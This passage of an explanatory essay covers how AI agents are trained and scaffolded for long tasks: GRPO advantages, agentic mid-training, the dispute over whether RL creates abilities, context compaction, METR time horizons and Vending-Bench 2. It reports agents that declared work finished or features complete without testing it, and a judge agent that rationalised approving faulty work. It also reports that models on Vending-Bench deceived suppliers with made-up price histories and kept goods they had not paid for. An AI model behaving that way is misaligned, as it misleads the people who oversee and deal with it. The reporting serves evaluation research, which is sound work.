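A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

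*REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. With eight attempts per task and the same scoring, the advantages would be as follows.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
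| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a large effect, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Chu and colleagues therefore removed questions too hard for their model, along with those too easy.

### One step among a hundred

Before reinforcement learning, the search agent in *REDSearcher* made about 100 tool calls per question. Each run received a single score at the end, so a poor search in a successful run received the same advantage as the search that found the answer. Working out which steps deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem.

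Abdulsalam and colleagues explain that comparing attempts partly solves this problem. Take a group with two successes and six failures, and suppose the model approached a credit union in both successes and in one failure. The advantages of those three runs add up to about 2.9, so training makes that step more likely. Suppose it also guessed the price of flour in one success and five failures. Those advantages add up to about −1.2, so training discourages guessing even though one successful run included it. A method that only imitated the successful runs would have copied the guess. In the researchers' symbol-rewriting world, this kind of imitation taught the model many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO mostly suppressed them.

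The comparison gets noisier as runs get longer. Suppose a task includes 100 yes-or-no choices that have no effect on the result, and the model makes each at random. In a group with four successes and four failures, each choice has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the successes from the failures perfectly, and the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is about 54 per cent. These coincidences cancel out over many groups, so the method still works, but it needs more runs, and each run also takes longer on a long task.

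Some developers add rewards for parts of a long run. *IQuest-Q1* describes doing this only where progress can be measured. It also describes sorting failures by cause, so that a broken test environment doesn't count against the model.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, had a model with 2 billion parameters write down, before each action, the probability q that its current plan would succeed. At the end of the run, each estimate earned

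I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An estimate of 80 per cent earns 0.96 if the run succeeds and loses 0.64 if it fails. The estimate then served as a provisional score for the step that followed it. Together with a reward for correctly predicting later events, this raised the average on seven search tests from 49.1 to 50.6 per cent, a small gain over ordinary GRPO.

Even a well-calibrated estimate would miss some decisive steps, such as the baker's joining a credit union in November.

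### What developers report about agentic mid-training

Agentic mid-training is next-token training on trajectories before reinforcement learning. Developers use it partly because a model that has seen few tool calls fails too often for reinforcement learning to start improving it.

Meituan's LongCat team (2026) gives this reason in the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*, which describes a model with 560 billion parameters. The team calls long interactions with tools "extremely scarce in real-world corpora" and says that planning is poorly represented too. The model's mid-training used 540 billion tokens, but that includes general text, and the team describes the agentic part only as moderate in scale.

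The LongCat team produced some trajectories from tutorials, using a method much like GEM, and others by running commands in small working programs. For some decisions, the team added several alternative actions and reasoning for choosing between them. On a test of customer-service agents, the resulting model had a higher pass@k (the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts) than one given the older mid-training.

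*IQuest-Q1* also describes suitable trajectories as scarce. It builds more than a million working software environments, runs an agent in each, and keeps the valid, complete runs for mid-training. It tracks progress partly by the model's next-token loss on unseen agent trajectories.

In *REDSearcher*, Chu and colleagues began with cheaper exercises. One trained the model to ignore irrelevant material by having it answer questions from a few relevant documents mixed with irrelevant ones. The model then practised longer searches in a local collection of tens of millions of pages. They decided against having a language model simulate the web over a long search because of the cost and because the content it made up would not stay correct and consistent.

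In *TRAJLONG*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined 10 billion tokens made from trajectories with 30 billion tokens of general text and code. They turned the trajectories into questions, such as what a file contained after a particular edit. To answer that, a model has to keep track of what the agent has already done.

Both groups compared models with and without mid-training after the same fine-tuning. The table gives scores in per cent.

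| Source | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 30 billion parameters | Average of four tests for search agents | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.1 | 54.4 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 36.5 | 51.1 |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3, 14 billion | Difficult web search (BrowseComp) | 12.5 | 11.8 |

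The large gains in software repair cannot all be attributed to trajectories, because the models without mid-training also lacked the 30 billion tokens of general text and code. When Peng and colleagues used only records of web searches as the trajectory part, the smaller model still scored 50.3 per cent on software repair, against 52.4 with records of programming. Perhaps models learn something from long searches that also helps with long repairs, or perhaps much of the gain came from the general text. Plain trajectories, without the questions, gave 53.6.

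In *REDSearcher*, reinforcement learning then added another 3.9 points to the average, slightly less than mid-training had. The agent also made fewer tool calls, down from 100.6 to 90.1 per question.

*Internalizing the Future* compares two kinds of mid-training on the same 200 billion tokens of trajectories. In one, the researchers inserted summaries of what happened later in the run. They then fine-tuned both models to write forecasts before acting. The model trained with summaries averaged 41.8 per cent on the search tests, compared with 37.4 per cent for the model trained without them. The second model had learned to write forecasts that looked right but were often poor predictions. The paper concludes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are good for drawing out existing abilities but poorly suited to adding new ones. Both models had mid-training on trajectories, though, so the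 comparison cannot show how a model would perform without it.

These reports support the premise that corpora hold few long records of goal pursuit, since developers would have little reason to build a million environments if they could download such records. Mid-training on trajectories uses the ordinary next-token loss, so its success also suggests that the data was more of a limitation than the training method. However, agents produced many of the trajectories, so the objection about teacher models applies too.

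### Habits that reinforcement learning needs

Mathematical text has a similar shortage on a smaller scale. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text for four habits of good problem-solvers: checking a result, giving up a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Checking and backtracking were infrequent even in these documents.

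They also gave two small models identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can calculate (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent and Llama-3.2-3B about 30. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did either.

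Gandhi and colleagues then trained Llama on worked examples that contained these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well, while examples padded with meaningless tokens left it at 30 to 35 per cent. Llama had lacked habits that reinforcement learning could strengthen, and having more room to write did not make up for that.

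Those examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers repeated the experiment with general mathematical text. They selected documents rich in the four habits and had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. A control set was rewritten the same way from documents with few such habits. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens. After next-token training on the first set, Llama improved through reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but after training on the control set it improved little. The rewriting model may have strengthened habits that were only faint in the documents, but rewriting alone cannot explain the difference.

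A habit can therefore be rare in text and still determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. This fits the finding by Men and colleagues that a few longer records made a large difference, but it gives less support to the view that ordinary web text is enough, because these habits were infrequent there.

### Creating abilities or drawing them out

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has, then the abilities that agents show afterwards must have come from training on text. If it creates new abilities, we can infer much less from the agents' success about what models learn from text.

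*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the current dispute by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

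Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. In 256 attempts at each problem, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving that problem at least once. Reinforcement learning might raise the first problem's success rate to 60 per cent and lower the second's to zero. The average success per attempt rises from 1 to 30 per cent, but the model can now solve only one of the problems.

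Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at finding solutions they could already reach. They suggested that longer training, or many turns of interaction with an environment, might do more.

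ProRL, a 2025 project, reported that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning solved problems that its base model missed even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same in their symbol world, using problems whose ordinary step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 17.5 per cent of them and none at the two hardest levels. The trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging steps into shortcuts. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, showed the same pattern when simplifying logic circuits. The new abilities combined steps learned by predicting text.

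*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) instead examined the model's internal features. It found 13 linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end, and took this as evidence that training had built them. This evidence seems weaker, because a feature that already existed could also be inactive early on if the model rarely encountered situations that activate it.

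*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning partly draws out abilities a model already has and partly improves its reasoning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, a small model solved all 29 of the problems studied that it had previously got wrong and would get right after reinforcement learning. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which they attribute partly to real gains in reasoning.

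### The first word of an answer

The most striking evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already has came in October 2026. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Starting with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the version trained by reinforcement learning. That training had also made the model more likely to start this way by itself.

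This happens because Olmo's mid-training data included worked reasoning written by other models, and 83 per cent of those passages began with "Okay". When the researchers changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" raised the model's score from 2.4 to 37.2 per cent.

So the ability was in the text, but the models that wrote those passages may have learned to reason through reinforcement learning. That cannot be the full explanation, since "Okay" already helped before mid-training.

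Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a smaller effect with Qwen3-4B and 120 harder problems. The base model solved 10.0 per cent and the trained model 19.3 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent, closing about a third of the gap. The researchers then let the trained model choose the next token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time, while the base model wrote the rest. This combination solved 18.4 per cent, closing nine tenths of the gap.

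Because these answers averaged over 6,000 tokens, four per cent meant about 250 interventions by the trained model per answer, and each affected everything after it. Simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" at set points, did not reproduce the benefit. Reinforcement learning had added judgement about a few hundred choices, and the base model could continue competently from each one. The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5 per cent of problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

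### What the dispute means for long tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems that a model can solve by thinking, using only the information in the prompt. On long tasks, it is harder to distinguish creating an ability from drawing out an existing one. Suppose a base model takes the right step 90 per cent of the time, and a task needs 100 right steps in a row. The model will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so it has less than a 3 per cent chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 37 per cent of the time. By the usual test, reinforcement learning has created an ability, even though it only made each step more reliable.

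The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude about text from the drawing-out view. A solution that appears once in 256 attempts is useful in mathematics, where a program can check every answer. A borrower cannot send a lender 256 applications and keep the best one, so an ability that a model shows once in several hundred attempts is little better than no ability for someone who wants a loan.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when the reward is combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information. Reward alone, it argues, mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do. On this view, agentic training has more scope to create abilities than training on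 mathematics does, because every reply from a bank or failing test gives the model new information.

This evidence partly weakens the sceptics' conclusion. These models learned more of the ability to reason from text than their ordinary answers showed, so a base model that gives up after one refusal may still have learned how people persist. The sceptics' doubt about reliability over many steps is harder to dismiss, because reinforcement learning makes the most difference there.

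### Sutton and Silver on experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, think text is the wrong foundation for agents. Their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that human data can take AI only so far and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience. For example, an agent that helps someone with their health over many months would learn from sleep and heart-rate measurements. They contrast this with training in which a person rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. Such a rating reflects what the person expects to work, so an agent trained on it cannot discover better answers that the rater would not recognise as better.

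Sutton went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later that year. He said that a system without a goal has no right or wrong action to learn, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. In his view, a language model learns what a person would do next, but not whether doing it was a good idea.

This describes next-token training fairly well, but it is less clear that it applies to a predictor that acts. When a program sends the emails a model writes, the model's output changes the world, and the model can read the replies.

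Patel answered that learning from experience works for language models because they were trained on text first. He argued that reinforcement learning could not have taught a model to solve olympiad problems from scratch, because the model would never have produced a solution to reward. AlphaProof, the essay's own example, fits his reply quite well. The theorem-proving system started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through practice.

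Silver's work also provides the best counterexample. AlphaZero learned Go and chess entirely by playing against itself. But one side wins almost every game of Go, so training can learn something even from two players who move at random. Sending random emails would never raise £40,000, so training would have no successes to learn from. For tasks like that, a model has to start with some knowledge of what people do, and experiments by Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the quality of this knowledge determines how much the model can gain from experience. Animals learn to pursue goals without text, so text may not be the only possible source of a good starting point, but no other source has yet produced an agent that can do a task such as writing to a bank.

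## What scaffolding supplies

A scaffold, which developers often call a harness, is the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, memory and instructions. It also gives the model information that did not exist during training. For example, a model may have learned to write a good letter to a bank, but the bank's reply arrives after training ends. The model can respond to the reply only if the scaffold adds it to the model's input.

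A scaffold is therefore a way of writing agent state into text while the agent works.

### One cycle

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A fundraising agent built the same way would work like this.

1. The scaffold puts together a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, any notes from earlier sessions, and the request to raise £40,000 by 28 February.
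2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user or a command, such as one that emails the credit union.
3. If the model wrote a command, the scaffold runs it.
4. The scaffold adds the command and its result to the end of the prompt, and the model reads the whole text again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no command. The scaffold then treats the job as finished and returns control to the user.

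A job can take hundreds of commands, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the job's history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Developers call this compaction.

In the policy gradient notation, the scaffold builds the history hₜ, and the model draws its next action from π(aₜ | hₜ). After compaction, the model draws from π(aₜ | m(hₜ)) instead, where m(hₜ) is the shortened history. Two histories with the same shortened version therefore lead to the same probabilities for the next action. If a summary omits the bank's refusal, the model will act as if the bank had never replied.

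### Where the state is kept

The parts of a scaffold hold different parts of the agent's state.

| Component | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and request | What the agent should achieve, and its limits | Raise £40,000 by 28 February. Sign nothing without asking. |
| Tool descriptions | What the agent can do | It can send email and search the web. |
| Task list | What it intends to do next | Get the miller's new price, then finish the forecast. |
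| Commands and results | What it has done and observed | It wrote to the bank on Monday. The bank refused on Tuesday. |
| Written reasoning | Why it made a choice | The credit union may not ask for a trading record. |
| Memory file | What it has learned, kept between sessions | The credit union lends to anyone with two months' membership. |

A scaffold records events as they happen, so its record can include the acting model's own state, which the training corpus could not. The scaffold helps less with the model's weaknesses, because someone has to notice a weakness before the instructions can account for it.

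*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any of it by hand. The agent could use only what it could reach in its context, so design decisions that engineers had agreed in a chat had to go into a file. The team first put all its instructions in one large file, but this took up context needed for the task and soon went out of date, and the agent couldn't tell which rules still applied. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that pointed to other documents. For complex work, they also kept plans with a log of progress and decisions, much like the baker's log.

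### What a summary loses

*Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide published by Anthropic, tests what survives compaction. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight documents about animals used in research on ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. Compaction reduced about 330,000 tokens of history to a 2,783-token summary, less than 1 per cent of the original length.

The summary recorded where the agent was in the task, including that it had read the second batch of documents but not yet written its note on them. It also contained all three main facts tested, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the documents' appendices. This pattern is what one would expect, but it comes from a single run with six facts, each checked only by searching the summary for a word or number.

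Losing an obscure detail does no harm unless the agent needs it later, which the agent often can't predict when it writes the summary. A summary of the baker's project written in November, for example, would probably have left out her new credit union membership.

Developers can limit the damage in several ways. A scaffold can delete old tool results but keep the commands that produced them, so that the agent can fetch a document again. In the same guide's run without compaction, the documents made up 96 per cent of the final context, so deleting old results would have freed most of the space. This works less well for results that the agent can't fetch again, such as a web page that has since changed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the complete log outside the context window and lets the model reread any part of it, so the model can recover lost detail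 if something prompts it to look.

### Failures that scaffolds were built to fix

Some jobs don't fit in one context window, even with compaction. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares them to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the shift before. A summary of that post by the GitHub user ericfode lists the failures Anthropic saw. Agents tried to do everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In later sessions, agents saw that some work existed and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

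Anthropic's remedy was to have one agent turn the specification into a task list and a coding agent work through it one feature at a time, leaving notes for the next session. Anthropic advises developers to keep test results in a structured file, progress in free-form notes, and the code's history in a version-control system.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that models still lost coherence as the context filled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, which the developers called "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, so they cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a written handover.

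Agents also praised their own mediocre work. The developers had a separate agent judge the work instead, but at first it was little better. It found real faults, then produced reasons to approve the work anyway. The developers had to rewrite its instructions several times before it was strict enough.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making simple video games. Working alone, it produced a program that looked right, but the characters in the games didn't respond to the controls. With a planner and a separate judge, it produced playable games at more than 20 times the cost. The improvement is large, but this was only one trial, and some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

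Several of these components became unnecessary as models improved. Opus 4.5 no longer showed context anxiety, so Anthropic called the resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the developers stopped dividing the work into separate stages, and the agent that wrote the code worked coherently for over two hours. They kept the planner because the model attempted less ambitious programs without it, and kept the judge for work at the edge of the model's ability. More recently, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

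### Do elaborate scaffolds help?

These are developers' accounts of their own products. Three outside comparisons give a more mixed picture.

In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Code and Codex with its own simpler scaffolds. METR measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, has the model act and read the result in a simple loop. The other, Triframe, has the model propose several actions at each step, then rates them and carries out the best.

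Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in ReAct. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent of resamples, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

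Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in *Just a Wrapper?*, an analysis of a public leaderboard that covers 18 models and eight sets of tasks. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After allowing for cost and the set of tasks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and reading files, the ranking of two models had only a 58 per cent chance of staying the same when both moved to another scaffold.

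These results depend heavily on the baseline, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Most of the alternatives were built for one set of tasks and may not work as well on others.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment with five models and three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. One scaffold was ReAct. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without using any tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault stopped some of the Claude models' attempts, so the last column gives the difference on the harder questions with those attempts counted as failures.

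| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder, faulty attempts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56 per cent with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. The gap therefore need not shrink as models improve. The smallest differences in the table mean little, because chance will usually put the best of three scores a few points above the worst.

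### Why the comparisons disagree

METR compared scaffolds that were all fairly good. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so it compared each commercial product with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the product's model. METR also tested the products without a user, although people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 ended many of its runs in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present.

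Starace's ReAct scaffold had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. Opus gained about as much from the plan-first scaffold as from the one with three roles, and the main things those two shared were a separate planning step and the same tools. Some of the 28 points may therefore come from the tools. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning, so a written plan may have substituted for it.

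A scaffold can supply information, such as the bank's reply or the contents of a file, and working habits, such as dividing up a job, checking the result and not stopping early. Training can teach a model the habits, which would explain why developers have been able to delete so many of their instructions. The scaffold still has to supply new information, such as what the bank wrote this morning. All of METR's scaffolds let the model run commands and read the results, so they differed mainly in the habits they encouraged, and models as strong as Opus 4.5 may already have had most of those. This explanation fits the three comparisons reasonably well, but none of them tested it.

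### Separating the scaffold from the training

Researchers could measure what scaffolding and agentic training each contribute by running a base model and an agentically trained version of it in the same scaffold, with and without a task list and memory file. If the notes helped the trained version much more than the base model, then the training would have taught it to use notes well.

None of these comparisons does this. They include no base models. Starace ran five models in the same scaffolds, but those models also differ in size, original training data and much else. Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 has the same weakness.

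The closest evidence comes from Ou and colleagues, who trained CodeLlama on rewritten how-to articles. Before that training, the model completed no WebArena tasks, although it received the task, its earlier actions and the current page at every step. Supplying this information was not enough for that model. But CodeLlama is old and small, it also struggled with the format of its commands, and nobody varied the scaffold.

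Developers also increasingly train models inside the scaffold the models will run in, which makes model and scaffold harder to separate. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the Codex models are trained with the Codex harness present. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used reinforcement learning to teach its Composer model to summarise its own context, a step called compaction. According to daily.dev, this halved the errors caused by compaction and used a fifth of the tokens, compared with a carefully written summarising prompt. The summary had the same role in both cases, so the improvement came from the model writing better summaries.

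### Whether the whole system has the goal

Some people conclude that the goal belongs to the whole system and not to the model. Chua's definition, "Model + Harness = the Agent", suggests this view. The request stays in a file when the context is cleared, and a developer could in principle replace the model halfway through the job without changing the goal. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that an evening, a short script and a data file are enough to build a working long-running agent. To provide persistence, the script only has to restart the model whenever the task list has unfinished items.

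Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor in which hundreds of agents worked on a single project, some for weeks. Planners created the tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026). No single agent had to keep the whole project in its context.

If a goal is defined by behaviour, this view seems right, though incomplete, because the model and scaffold pursue the outcome together. It would also suit those who doubt that training on text is enough, since they named the surrounding software as one possible source of long-term goal pursuit.

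The objection is that a script can make a model try again but can't make it choose a better action. If a model run in a loop wrote the same email to the same bank every morning, it would be persistent but would never raise £40,000. The definition also requires the agent to change its actions when they stop working, so the model has to read the recorded state and draw the right conclusion from it.

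In one Claude Code run that METR observed, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. The plan and the evidence against it were both in the text. METR suggests that the model may have avoided unchecking completed items, in which case the task list made things worse. In another task with a limited number of queries, the model used most of them on a script that never printed the answers.

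Haiku 4.5 had a similar but larger problem. On the easier questions in Starace's experiment, it scored about 23 per cent when it wrote a plan and then followed it from a fresh prompt, compared with about 46 per cent with its best scaffold. Opus 4.7 did well with the same plan-first arrangement on the harder questions, so a written plan can evidently help one model and hurt another.

A scaffold can also preserve bad decisions. Lopopolo reports that Codex copied patterns already in the team's code, including poor ones, and that engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning this up. They later wrote their standards into the project and set other agents to look for violations. The project lasted five months, but people chose its priorities and checked its results throughout, so they were partly responsible for its persistence.

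## How long current agents keep to a goal

With agentic training and a scaffold, the strongest public models now have about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days. This figure is called a time horizon, and what we can infer from it about keeping to a goal depends on how METR measures task length.

### How METR measures a time horizon

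METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

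METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours, the agent's chance of completing it is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about an hour for 50 per cent success and 15 minutes for 80 per cent, imply that β is close to 1, so the model should complete about 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

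The curve averages over tasks that vary in difficulty. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR doesn't count a job as long if people could split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

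### From one hour to 27

The first four horizons in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision with 228 tasks. Cotra (2026) reports the fifth in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the last in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after testing models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

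| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | up to 27 hours | not given here |

Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The tasks changed between those dates, so the small difference means little.

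The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treats human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

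Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within that 2-to-30-minute range, but none of the rise since then did.

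### What task length leaves out

An agent with a 27-hour horizon may work for less than 27 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look things up less.

The baker might have put 60 hours of work into her project, but it lasted all winter, and she spent most of that time waiting for replies. METR's measure would count only the 60 hours. An agent in her place would have to remember what it was waiting for and notice when a reply was late. Unlike her project, a long stretch of uninterrupted programming doesn't test either ability.

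METR's tasks also have clear success criteria that software can check. The people METR times are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who already knows it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

The November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general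 index of AI ability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are unreliable, because converting scores on Epoch's index into task lengths for the extrapolation adds error, and some of the real requests may have been impossible to complete. But METR's own findings about messy tasks would predict a gap in this direction.

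### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests persistence more directly. A model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. The model has to buy stock, deal with suppliers and stay coherent throughout.

GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 results with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds three newer models.

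| Model | Average final balance | Profit per simulated day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | about $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | about $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | about $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | about $24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, but the difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. With so few runs of each model, only the larger gaps are informative.

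All three newer models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments as a written policy. The agents were still trying to make money, but by means that a real owner would probably have forbidden. A score based only on the final balance doesn't discourage this.

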